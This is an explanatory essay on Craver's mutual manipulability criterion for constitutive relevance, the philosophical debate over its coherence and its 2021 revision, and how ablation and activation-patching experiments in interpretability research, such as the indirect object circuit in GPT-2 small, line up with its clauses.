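# Craver's Mutual Manipulability Criterion and the Validation of Circuits in Neural Networks

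## What does the mutual manipulability criterion say?

The mutual manipulability criterion (MM) is a test for deciding whether a part of a system belongs to the mechanism behind something the system does. The philosopher of science Carl Craver set it out in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Critics objected that the second half of this is incoherent, and in 2021 Craver and two co-authors published a revision. The criterion is also relevant to interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial neural networks and claim that particular small sets of parts carry out some behaviour of the network. Much of their evidence comes from changing parts and observing the output, which addresses the first half of the criterion but not the second.

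### Working parts and other parts

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head. According to Craver, Glennan and Povich's *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), neuroscientists can trace this reversal from start to finish. Touch receptors turn the pressure into an electrical signal, two sensory neurons called ALML and ALMR pass it on through intervening networks, and motor neurons drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. At the same time, the worm's gut digests food, unrelated neurons fire, and every cell burns fuel. Many parts of the worm are therefore active while it reverses, but only some of them have anything to do with reversing.

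Philosophers call the behaviour that needs explaining, here the worm's reversal, the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. Constitutive relevance is the relation between each of those parts and the phenomenon. Craver and colleagues point out that, strictly, mechanisms are for things the worm does, not for the worm or its nervous system. Relevance is therefore always relative to a phenomenon, and a neuron could be relevant to reversing but not to laying eggs.

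In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanation, which explains something by its earlier causes, from constitutive explanation, which explains it by its parts. When a balloon expands in a warm room, the etiological explanation is that the temperature rose. The constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules inside the balloon now move faster and push harder on its skin. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the same distinction in psychology with the questions of how children come to be able to recall episodes from their lives and how human beings encode such memories. An answer to the first question might mention conversations with parents, but those conversations are not part of the mechanism that encodes a memory, even if they helped it develop.

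Both sorts of explanation need a rule for what to leave out. Salmon said little about the constitutive sort, and Craver set out to supply a rule for parts. He modeled it on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, which holds, roughly, that one thing is causally relevant to another if intervening on the first can change the second.

### The three conditions

Craver writes S for the whole system and ψ (psi) for what it does, X for a part and φ (phi) for what the part does. In the worm's case S is the worm, ψ is reversing when touched, X is the ALML neuron and φ is its firing. On MM, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

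- Parthood: X is a part of S.
- The bottom-up condition: some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- The top-down condition: some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Both conditions about change must hold in the circumstances relevant to the request for explanation. If a neuron affects reversal only when a worm is close to freezing, that effect does not make it part of the explanation of how worms ordinarily reverse. The word "some" in the conditions means that a part can qualify even if most ways of disturbing it make no difference, as long as one does.

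Craver then restates the conditions about change more exactly, as two conditionals that he labels CR1 and CR2:

- CR1: if an ideal intervention sets φ to a value φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- CR2: if an ideal intervention sets ψ to a value ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

The letters f and g stand for whatever functions link the two variables. In the simplest case, each variable is either "on" or "off", and CR1 might then mean that the reversal is off when the neuron is off.

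The notion of an ideal intervention comes from Woodward. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, quotes the book's definition, on which an ideal intervention on φ with respect to ψ is a change in φ that changes ψ, "if at all, only via the change in" φ. Suppose an experimenter silences the ALML neuron with a drug that also relaxes the worm's muscles. If the worm then stays put when touched, the result is not evidence about the neuron's role, because the drug could have stopped the movement by relaxing the muscles. Woodward requires only that an ideal intervention be logically possible, not that anyone be able to carry it out, so the definition sets a standard for judging real experiments, all of which fall short of it to some degree.

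Although CR1 and CR2 have the form of causal claims in Woodward's theory, Craver denies that they describe causes. He argues that most causal relations run one way, whereas constitutive relations always run both ways, and that the part's activity does not precede the whole's. The argument from direction is weak because, as Schindler replies, Woodward's theory allows causal cycles and the nervous system has many feedback loops, so dependence in both directions can be causal. A better reason for Craver's denial is that the neuron's firing is part of the reversing, and a thing does not cause a whole that includes it.

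Schindler also worries that MM leaves the direction of explanation open. Mechanisms explain phenomena and not the other way round, but the relation MM describes is the same in both directions. This would be a serious problem if MM defined constitutive relevance. It is much less serious if MM is a test, because a test can use evidence from both directions without implying anything about the direction of explanation. Schindler accepts this, but he finds passages in the book that suggest a definition, and he thinks a mere test would be redundant. Craver and colleagues insist that Craver always offered MM as an answer to a question about what evidence would entitle a scientist to say that a part belongs to a mechanism.

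### Three kinds of experiment

Craver did not derive these conditions from a theory of parts and wholes. He took them from what neuroscientists do when they want to know whether a part matters, and he found three common kinds of experiment. Craver and colleagues illustrate all three with the worm:

- In an inhibitory, or interference, experiment one removes or silences the ALML neuron, touches the head, and looks to see whether the worm still reverses.
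- In a stimulation experiment one injects current into the neuron and looks to see whether the worm reverses.
- In an activation experiment one taps the worm's head and records from the neuron while the worm reverses.

Interference and stimulation are bottom-up experiments, in which the experimenter acts on a part and observes the whole. They bear on CR1. Activation is top-down. The experimenter sets off the behaviour of the whole and observes the part, which provides evidence for CR2. To set off the behaviour, the experimenter supplies the conditions in which the animal regularly produces it, in this case a tap on the head. Much ordinary brain research is of this kind. In a passage that the blog post *Taxonomies of Experiment II* (2009) reproduces, Craver lists brain scans of people performing a task, electrical recordings from single neurons, and the experiments behind Hodgkin and Huxley's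 model of the nerve impulse. A footnote in the book mentions a fourth kind of experiment, in which the experimenter suppresses the behaviour of the whole and looks for changes in the parts. Craver sets it aside as very rare in neuroscience.

An earlier article, *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver 2002), uses experiments on rodent navigation to explain why more than one kind of experiment is needed. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, while rats moved through a maze. Some of the neurons fired in bursts whenever the rat was at a particular spot and facing a particular way. Later researchers could predict a rat's path from such recordings. But the recordings don't show whether the rat uses this activity to navigate, because the firing and the navigating could both be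 effects of something else.

An interference experiment can address that doubt. In 1996 several groups reported on mice in which they had deleted a gene for the NMDA receptor in only one region of the hippocampus. Neurons need this receptor, a protein, to strengthen certain connections. Normal mice quickly learn to swim straight to a platform hidden under water, but the altered mice swam about at random, and their neurons marked out places much less sharply. However, deleting a gene can cause wider damage. The mice might have failed because the deletion upset the cells or the wiring in some way unrelated to the receptor's normal work.

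So experiments that enhance a component are useful. In 1999 Tang and colleagues engineered adult mice to make more of a version of the receptor that predominates in young animals. These mice learned faster than ordinary ones and remembered for longer. It is hard to attribute this improvement to accidental damage, or to a common cause, since the experimenters changed the receptor themselves. Craver still treats the result as open to criticism. He claims that each method has its own weakness, which the others help to offset, so one should judge them together.

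The two conditions in MM screen out different things. Without CR1, the bottom-up condition, anything active during the behaviour would qualify. CR2, the top-down condition, is needed to screen out background conditions such as a worm's oxygen supply. A worm deprived of oxygen will not reverse, so its oxygen supply meets CR1. But if tapping the worm's head to make it reverse does not change the oxygen supply, CR2 is not met, and MM does not justify counting oxygen as a working part of the reversal.

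### What success and failure imply

Craver states the logic of the test in two sentences, which later writers have picked over with some care. If one can change the whole by changing the part and the part by changing the whole, that is enough to establish relevance. If one can do neither, that is enough to establish irrelevance. Write B for success from the bottom up, T for success from the top down and R for relevance, taking parthood for granted:

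- (B and T) implies R.
- (not B and not T) implies not R.

Neither rule applies when manipulation succeeds in only one direction, and Craver and colleagues say that relevance is then indeterminate. Together, the rules make success in both directions sufficient for relevance and success in at least one direction necessary. They fall short of a full definition, which would need a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

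Craver's own example of what the test should exclude does not fit easily with this. When a person works on a mental task, blood flow rises in parts of the brain, and researchers use brain scanners to detect the rise and infer that neurons are active. Nobody thinks the rise is a step in doing the task. It is what Craver calls a sterile effect, something a mechanism produces that contributes nothing further to the phenomenon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the same case to show that a correlation need not explain anything.

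In terms of MM, the rise in blood flow passes from the top down, since starting the task brings it on. It fails from the bottom up. Craver's ground for ruling it out is that preventing the increase would not prevent the person from performing the task. (The example concerns only the increase. A brain with no blood supply performs no tasks at all.)

But one success and one failure make a mixed result, which under the rules above excludes nothing. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, base an objection on this passage. They argue that Craver wants to tell components from non-components, and that he repeatedly infers from a failed test that some part is a mere correlate, which he could do only if MM were necessary as well as sufficient. Craver and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this charge by pointing out that in the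 book Craver repeatedly calls the condition sufficient, states it with "if" and never with "only if", and gives counterexamples to its being necessary.

Craver and colleagues have the better case on the wording, but the blood-flow argument needs a stronger rule than the one they defend. Under the rule as stated, the rise in blood flow merely fails to qualify. Excluding it requires a further premise, such as that nothing else in the brain compensated when the experimenter prevented the rise. That premise is easy to grant for blood flow, because physiologists know a great deal about what blood does, but it would need its own evidence for a part whose role is unknown.

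### Circuits in neural networks

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can read and alter, such as a single artificial neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. A component's output on a given input is its activation. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that, researchers claim, carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with "Mary". To test the claim, they may ablate a component, replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. They may also use activation patching, copying a component's activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Either method can show that a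 component affects the output, but a component can do so without implementing the behaviour. An attention head might supply something the model needs for almost every sentence, so that removing it disrupts the choice of name along with everything else. Or the replacement value might be so unlike what the later layers normally receive that this alone makes them go wrong. A researcher who wants to say that the head belongs to the mechanism for choosing the name therefore needs further evidence. Craver's top-down condition suggests checking whether the head's own activity changes when the model is given that choice to make.

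## Is the criterion coherent, and does the 2021 revision repair it?

Most of the criticism of MM concerns CR2, the top-down condition. CR2 requires an ideal intervention on the behaviour of a whole that changes one of its parts, and several philosophers argue that no such intervention could exist. In 2021 Craver and his co-authors gave up intervening on a whole and rewrote the condition. The new version avoids the charge of incoherence, but scientists cannot use it to show that a part is irrelevant.

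### The impossible intervention

The Mimosa plant folds its leaves when something touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), use the plant to show what CR2 requires. To establish that the potassium release belongs to the mechanism for folding, a botanist would need an intervention that changes the folding and affects the potassium only by way of the folding. Touching the plant looks like such an intervention. They argue that it is not:

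1. The touch causes the plant to fold.
2. The folding cannot change unless at least one of its components changes too. So the touch also causes a change in some component, say the potassium release.
3. The touch could cause both changes in only three ways. It could cause the folding, which then causes the release. It could cause the release, which then causes the folding. Or it could cause each of them by a separate route.
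4. The release is part of the folding, and parts and wholes do not cause each other. That leaves only the separate routes.
5. An ideal intervention on the folding must have no separate route to the release. So the touch is not an ideal intervention.

The same argument applies to any other cause of the folding and to any other mechanism. It implies that every intervention on a phenomenon is "fat-handed", the term philosophers use for an intervention that works by two routes at once.

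Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), extend the argument to CR1. If a neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversal, it does not cause the reversal. So if silencing the neuron changes the reversal, the silencing must also affect the reversal by a separate route. Under Craver's rule, a part is irrelevant when manipulation fails in both directions. If manipulation means ideal intervention, it therefore always fails in both, and no phenomenon has any components.

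Step 2 relies on supervenience, a claim about how wholes depend on their parts. Craver and colleagues concede that denying supervenience would not avoid the problem, because the problem arises from overlap alone. They cite David Lewis, who observed that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half.

Another way out is to relax the definition of an intervention, as Woodward did in 2015, so that an intervention may also change the things on which its target non-causally depends. Touching the Mimosa then qualifies. But Baumgartner and Casini point out that the results of such an experiment are poor evidence, because the touch alone would explain why the folding and the potassium release change together. Similarly, starting a car's engine both sets the car moving and runs the air conditioning, but this doesn't show that the air conditioning helps to move the car.

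### Leuridan's two objections

Bert Leuridan had raised a related difficulty in 2012. On Woodward's theory, a part and a whole that satisfied CR1 and CR2 would each cause the other. Leuridan accepts this and treats constitutive relevance as a kind of causation that runs both ways between levels. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this would block their argument, since it removes step 4. But it also creates causal loops in which wholes and parts act on each other instantaneously while occupying the same place. Few philosophers who write about mechanisms will accept that, and it is hard to see what calling the relation "causal" would still add.

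Leuridan also objected to the parthood condition. If a part is anything that lies within the space and time the whole occupies, too many things satisfy MM. His counterexample is endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another. A bacterium inside an insect might affect the insect's behaviour, and respond to it, without being part of the insect in any ordinary sense.

### Defending the criterion by dividing the phenomenon

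Piccinini replies in a Brains blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so an argument that they are impossible must have gone wrong somewhere. Nobody doubts that one can tap a worm and record from a neuron. The dispute is over whether the tap is an ideal intervention on the whole reversal, which his reply does not settle. Felipe Romero, who had discussed the same tension in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), makes a similar distinction in the comments. He says that he was criticising one way of formalising MM and wanted to keep the insight behind it.

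Piccinini gives a more useful account of the experiments, in which both top-down and bottom-up interventions work through ordinary causal chains. In a top-down experiment, the experimenters act on the input to the phenomenon, and the effect passes to the component. In a bottom-up experiment, they act on a component, which affects other components and, through them, the output.

Baumgartner listed five assumptions behind his argument and asked which one Piccinini rejected. Piccinini rejected the list of three causal arrangements in step 3. He argued that when someone pushes a shopping cart, the groceries move because they are part of the loaded cart, so the push has one mixed route, a causal link followed by a link of constitution. Baumgartner answered that on Woodward's theory the push still causes a change in two different variables, and so has two routes. Even if Piccinini is right about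 how to count routes, mixed routes would not make a good test, because one must already know that something is a component before one can identify a mixed route to it. Krickel notes in the same thread that Woodward's relaxed definition is empty as an account of relevance for the same reason.

Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), develops a more careful defence by dividing the phenomenon into stages. For example, an experimenter puts a mouse into a water maze at t1, the mouse's hippocampus is active at t3, and the mouse finds the platform at t4. Putting the mouse in somewhere else would have changed the activity at t3, and changing that activity might have made the mouse reach the platform later. On Krickel's account, a component's activity is relevant if it is a spatial part of the phenomenon, an effect of one stage and a cause of another.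 The activity of the mouse's stomach normally isn't relevant, because it is neither an effect nor a cause of any stage. The hippocampal activity doesn't overlap with the stage that causes it or the stage it causes, so both causal claims can be true without a whole acting on its own part. Constitutive relevance remains distinct from causation because the activity is still part of the swim as a whole.

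### The 2021 revision

Craver and colleagues adopt a similar remedy. They build on Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018), which argued that top-down interventions violate Woodward's conditions and that many supposed relations between levels are causal. Craver and colleagues describe the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, ψ-in, and ends with an output, ψ-out, rather than as a thing S that does something. For the worm, ψ-in is the tap on the head and ψ-out is the backward movement. Woodward's theory allows the experimenter to intervene on ψ-in by tapping the worm, because the tap comes before the neuron's firing and does not contain it.

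The revised criterion is called matched interlevel experiments (MIE). It counts an entity X and its activity φ as relevant to a mechanism that ψs if all of the following hold:

- CR1i (inhibition): when an experimenter brings about ψ-in while preventing or inhibiting φ, ψ-out changes or does not occur.
- CR1e (excitation): when an experimenter stimulates φ, ψ-out occurs.
- CR2* (activation): when an experimenter brings about ψ-in and observes ψ-out, φ occurs too.
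- Matching: the φ in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as the φ in the top-down experiment, and the two fall within overlapping ranges of values.

Scientists often describe activation experiments as merely correlational. Craver and colleagues call this a half-truth, because the experimenter sets the input and so tests whether the input drives φ when it also produces the output.

Matching is needed because the other three clauses could be true of different activities that share a name. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and stimulating the neuron far more strongly can poison and kill it. Brushing therefore affects the firing rate, and the firing rate can affect whether the neuron dies, but no amount of brushing will kill the neuron, because the rates that brushing produces do not overlap with the rates that kill. Activities can also differ in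 kind. If a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts and the experimenter stimulates it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second, both might be recorded as "activation", although they are different activities. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much overlap is enough.

MIE has no parthood condition. Craver and colleagues credit Leuridan with the point that the condition is empty if S is just a name for the collection of relevant parts. Without the condition, Leuridan's endosymbiosis example no longer applies, since the bacterium's relevance now depends on its causal position rather than on whether it lies inside the insect.

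Craver and colleagues distinguish the evidence that a part is relevant, which MIE concerns, from the fact that makes it relevant, which is causal betweenness. φ is causally between ψ-in and ψ-out when ψ-in contributes to producing φ and φ contributes to producing ψ-out. They do not define betweenness by probabilities, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach did, because an intermediate event can make an outcome less likely and still be a step towards it, as in Salmon's example of a goal scored off the referee's head. They also do not define it by experimental results, so a part can lie between input and output and still fail MIE, as a spare kidney can.

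### What the revision gives up

In their 2025 paper Baumgartner and Casini reply that MIE turns constitution into causation. On the new picture, the phenomenon is the relation between input and output. Tapping the worm changes the input to the reversal but not that relation, which one could change only by doing something like rewiring the worm's brain. So MIE involves no mutual dependence between whole and part, only the familiar problem of finding what lies on a causal route. This describes the evidence correctly. Craver and colleagues can still say that the neuron's firing is a part of the reversing and not a cause of it, but MIE includes no separate test for that. The objection defeats the attempt to base a distinct, non-causal kind of explanation on a distinct kind of experiment, but it does not affect a scientist who wants to know which neurons carry the signal from the tap to the muscles.

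A more practical complaint is that MIE can't be used to show that a part is irrelevant, because nothing follows when a part fails any of its clauses. Baumgartner and Casini point out that this keeps MIE from being a neutral test in the debate over whether thinking can extend beyond the body. For example, one writer has used MIE to argue that a wearable holographic display is a component of the process by which its user predicts a protein's structure. MIE could be used to support that claim but never to refute it.

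This complaint is closely related to the dispute over whether Craver meant MM as a necessary condition. Baumgartner and Casini (2017) argue that he did, based on page 159 of his book, which gives the rules for relevance and irrelevance. Craver and colleagues reply that this argument misplaces a negation, so that failure in one direction is enough for irrelevance. They cite the wording on pages 104, 141, 153, 154 and 159 to support their own reading.

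In 2025 Baumgartner and Casini pointed instead to pages 149, 156 and 259, where Craver rules parts out after a failed test, and to page 111, where he requires a good explanation to describe "all and only" the relevant components. Their criticism holds on this point, because a test that can only include parts cannot show whether an explanation contains only relevant ones. MIE has no counterpart to MM's rule that a part is irrelevant when manipulation fails in both directions.

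Baumgartner and Casini also complain that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that a causal path runs from ψ-in through φ to ψ-out. In that case CR2* and either of the bottom-up clauses would be enough, and Matching would have no purpose. Or it might mean that influence can travel the whole way. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold affects hair growth. If the drug cannot lower testosterone that far, there is a path from the drug to the hair but no influence travels along it. Craver and colleagues probably intend this stronger meaning, since they write of a continuous productive process, and it explains why they want Matching.

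However, Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which a part passes MIE although no influence passes through it. Transposed to the worm, the case needs a second neuron that also responds to taps, and some background condition with three states:

- In state one, the neuron under test fires whether or not anyone taps the worm, and the worm reverses only if both neurons are active. Silencing the neuron during a tap prevents the reversal, so CR1i holds.
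- In state two, taps have no effect on the neuron, but stimulating it makes the worm reverse. CR1e holds.
- In state three, a tap makes both neurons fire, but only the other one drives the reversal. The neuron is active while the worm reverses, so CR2* holds.

The firing is the same in each state, so Matching holds as well. But the tap does not move the worm through this neuron in any state, so the case is a successful counterexample to MIE as written. MIE looks easy to repair, though, because the counterexample depends on running the three experiments in different states. If all three had to take place in the same state, the neuron would fail at least one of them.

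A third possible meaning of "between" causes more trouble. Craver and colleagues want to count stable supports, such as parts of a bicycle's frame, as components, even though the input does not affect them. Baumgartner and Casini object that these supports are not causally between input and output. If anything the process depends on qualifies, then gravity and moderate temperatures are components of almost every mechanism. One could restrict the supports to parts of the system that acts, but that would bring back the S and the parthood condition that the revision removed. The objection holds against the claim that all constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, but it does not affect parts that respond to the input and help to produce the output.

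### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory starts from the impossibility argument. If nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing one of its components by a separate route, they propose, then that is what constitution consists in. On their No De-Coupling theory, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set of activities that meets four conditions:

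- Parthood: the activities in the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon, among the variables under study, is also a cause of at least one activity in the set.
- Minimality: removing any one activity from the set would break the coupling.
- No De-Coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes of the phenomenon researchers add to the study.

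Their example is a moving car, and the set consists of the running engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle and the turning wheels. Whatever slows the car affects at least one of these. A crash might also warp the ashtray, but the coupling remains without the ashtray in the set, so Minimality excludes it. It excludes the air conditioning for the same reason. Minimality also answers Krickel's objection to the theory's 2016 forerunner, which had no such condition. She imagined someone stopping a car with a huge hammer and breaking the windshield in the process, and asked what would keep the windshield from counting as a component.

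Unlike MIE, the theory separates components from everything else and distinguishes constitution from causation, but it requires a lot of evidence. Baumgartner and Casini hold that no single experiment could establish that a part is a component, because a model with common causes and no constitution will always fit the same results. Researchers must instead manipulate the phenomenon in as many ways and against as many backgrounds as they can, looking for a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any member of the proposed set of components. If they find one, that set is wrong, although any particular member might still belong to a better set. If they keep failing to find one, they may infer constitution as the best explanation of the failure. To conclude that a part is irrelevant, they need a long and unsuccessful search for an adequate set that includes it.

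Krickel doubts that scientists reason this way. She also points out that coupling is a property of sets, so researchers would need a candidate for the rest of the mechanism before they could judge whether a single neuron is a component.

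## How do ablation and patching experiments match the criterion?

Interpretability researchers have an experiment for each of the three experimental clauses of MIE. Ablating a component corresponds to silencing a neuron in the worm. Patching or steering it corresponds to stimulating the neuron, and recording its activation during a task corresponds to recording from the neuron after a tap. Few writers describe the experiments in these terms, so the correspondence is mostly an inference from what each experiment does.

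### Links to Craver's tradition

Several philosophers have connected interpretability to Craver's tradition. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into sub-functions and assigning each one to a part. Their main example is a group of neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers who found these neurons worried that the neurons might respond only to particular curved objects, so they tested them on synthetic curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. This experiment is top-down because the researchers varied the input and observed the part. They also built a curve detector by setting a network's weights by hand, and it responded much as the original did, but MIE has no clause for this kind of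 evidence.

One objection to the whole approach is that a neural network may not have parts in Craver's sense, because it is a mathematical object and the chips that run it usually have no physical unit for each artificial neuron. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, replies that one can treat a description of the network as a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out the hardware. Such a sketch is enough for MIE, which requires only that a researcher can set and record what a component does.

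Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, come closer to the criterion's logic. They observe that researchers often infer a component's role by intervening on it and watching the output, and they argue that the field neglects other ways behaviour can inform the search for mechanisms. However, they recommend careful study of edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which does not require recording from any component.

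Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of a website on how to evaluate claims about circuits, explicitly uses Craver's mutual manipulability criterion to separate components that implement a computation from components that merely take part in it. But it states the criterion with "if and only if", whereas Craver offered a sufficient condition. The website's version therefore excludes a component that fails in one direction from the mechanism, while Craver's leaves the matter open if the component succeeds in the other direction.

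### An experiment for each clause

| Clause of MIE | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i (inhibition) | Tap the head with the neuron silenced, and see whether the worm reverses | Run a task sentence with a head ablated, and see whether the model still picks the right name |
| CR1e (excitation) | Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm reverses | Run a sentence that lacks the cue, patch in the head's activation from a task sentence, and see whether the right name returns |
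| CR2* (activation) | Tap the head and record from the neuron as the worm reverses | Run a task sentence and record the head's activation as the model picks the name |
| Matching | The firing is of the same kind and in an overlapping range throughout | The activations that the researcher imposes resemble those that the researcher records |

A language model does nothing without an input, so researchers use a corrupted input as the equivalent of not tapping the worm. The corrupted input resembles the task sentence, which they call the clean input, but lacks whatever triggers the behaviour. For "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", a corrupted version might replace the second "John" with "Peter", so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer.

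Patching can then go in two directions, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of each. If a corrupted activation lowers performance in a clean run, the component is necessary. If a clean activation restores performance in a corrupted run, the component is sufficient. "Sufficient" here means sufficient while the rest of the model runs normally, just as a stimulated neuron is sufficient only in a worm with working muscles. Researchers can also stimulate a component by steering, which adds a chosen pattern to its activation at a chosen strength. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares interventions on networks with optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to activate or suppress individual neurons.

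Recording needs more care in a network than in a worm. An attention head produces some output on every input, so observing that it is active during the task shows very little. Craver and colleagues note that an activation experiment has a control condition, in which the experimenter does not set off the behaviour. For a head, the control is the corrupted sentence, and the evidence is the difference between the recordings on the original and corrupted sentences.

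### What to put in a component's place

Silencing a neuron leaves it in a state it often occupies anyway. An attention head has no such resting state, so researchers who ablate one must choose which values to substitute for its output.

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an attention head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes whatever varies across a reference set of inputs. But the head may never produce this average on any single input. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that such substitutions use only values that components take on actual inputs.

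The matching clause seems to favour resampling for this reason, although Craver and colleagues' wording does not quite cover the case. The clause concerns the activity that the experimenter inhibits. In an ablation, that is the head's ordinary activity, which matches the recordings whatever replaces it. The definition of an ideal intervention does not exclude bizarre replacement values either. Such a value may disrupt the later layers, but it does so through the head's output, as the definition requires.

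The natural repair is to extend Matching to the replacement value, so that a head must receive a value it takes on ordinary inputs where the behaviour does not occur. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner similarly suggest that an intervention's effects should not be explicable as mere departures from the training data. Even resampling does not guarantee that the model as a whole is in a state that a real sentence would produce. For example, one head may have the value it takes on a sentence about Peter while every other head is processing a sentence about Mary.

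Strong steering violates Matching even under Craver and colleagues' wording. It resembles their example of a neuron that dies when overstimulated, since strong enough steering can produce effects that no input could produce through that component. Mechanistic Validity recommends trying at least five strengths. The results are relevant to MIE only at strengths within the recorded range.

*FlyHack* (2026) shows how much the choice of replacement matters. In models of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows that of real flies, the experimenters kept a small set of connections, ablated all the others, and checked whether the model's output still matched the motion in at least six of eight video clips. When they replaced the ablated connections with zero, a step-by-step search found no adequate set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. When they used averages over the same clip instead,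 the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output stage. Information about the clip had leaked in through the averages. Connections that do not link the input to the output cannot be causally between them, so tracing the paths revealed a mistake that could not be seen from the performance score.

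### Causal mediation

Craver and colleagues remark that constitutive relevance, on their account, is a kind of causal mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. Interpretability researchers already use mediation analysis. Wang and colleagues describe their main technique as a generalisation of earlier mediation analysis on language models. So it is fair to ask what the criterion adds to these methods.

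Let x be the clean sentence and x′ the corrupted one. Write M(x) for a head's activation on x, and Y(x, m) for the model's preference for the right name when it reads x with the head's activation fixed at m. The two directions of patching measure these differences:

- Corrupted into clean: Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))
- Clean into corrupted: Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

If the head responds in the same way to both sentences, M(x) equals M(x′) and both differences are zero. A nonzero difference therefore shows that the change of sentence affects the head and that this effect reaches the output. One patch provides both top-down and bottom-up evidence, using values that the head actually takes. Zero ablation provides only bottom-up evidence. If a head supplies something every sentence needs, setting it to zero will do damage. Patching it between two sentences that need it equally will have no effect,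 because the head fails the top-down condition, as oxygen does in the worm.

The two differences need not agree. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. Corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing, while restoring one in a corrupted run brings the name back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one loses the name, and restoring one does not bring it back. MIE requires success in both directions, so patching in only one does not satisfy it. The criterion adds little for researchers who already patch both ways between well-chosen sentences. It is more useful as a check on studies that report only that zeroing a component reduced performance.

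### The indirect object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 is a convenient case for going through the criterion's clauses. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and was tiny by the standards of the time. The task, indirect object identification, is the one in the Mary and John example, where the model has to complete the sentence with the name that has occurred only once. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The logit difference, which is the right name's raw score minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56.

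Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads and argued that they carry out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". These later heads, called name movers, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The inhibition clause, CR1i, has the most evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the model on task sentences but replaced the activations on selected connections with those from sentences with three unrelated names. Doing this to the direct connections from three late heads to the output greatly reduced the logit difference, which is how they found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers, and for heads that affected those. They also tested each of the 26 heads within the circuit, if necessary after removing some of the others, and every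 head made a difference of at least 1% of the original score. Because the substituted activations came from real sentences with the same grammar, this part of the work also does well on Matching.

Wang and colleagues' recordings of where the heads attended bear on the activation clause, CR2*. On task sentences, name movers gave an average of 0.59 of their attention to the right name. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers shifted attention towards the first "John", so their activity depends on information from earlier in the sentence. They also changed the input so that the behaviour often failed. When an extra sentence repeated "Mary" as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too. This resembles the suppression experiments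 that Craver set aside as rare in neuroscience.

The evidence is weakest for the excitation clause, CR1e. The main experiments put corrupted activations into clean runs and never the reverse. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* concludes that the work contains only lesion-style evidence. This is a little harsh, because Wang and colleagues also did a stimulation experiment on individual heads in isolation. They calculated what a name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name ranked in the top five of the head's output in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

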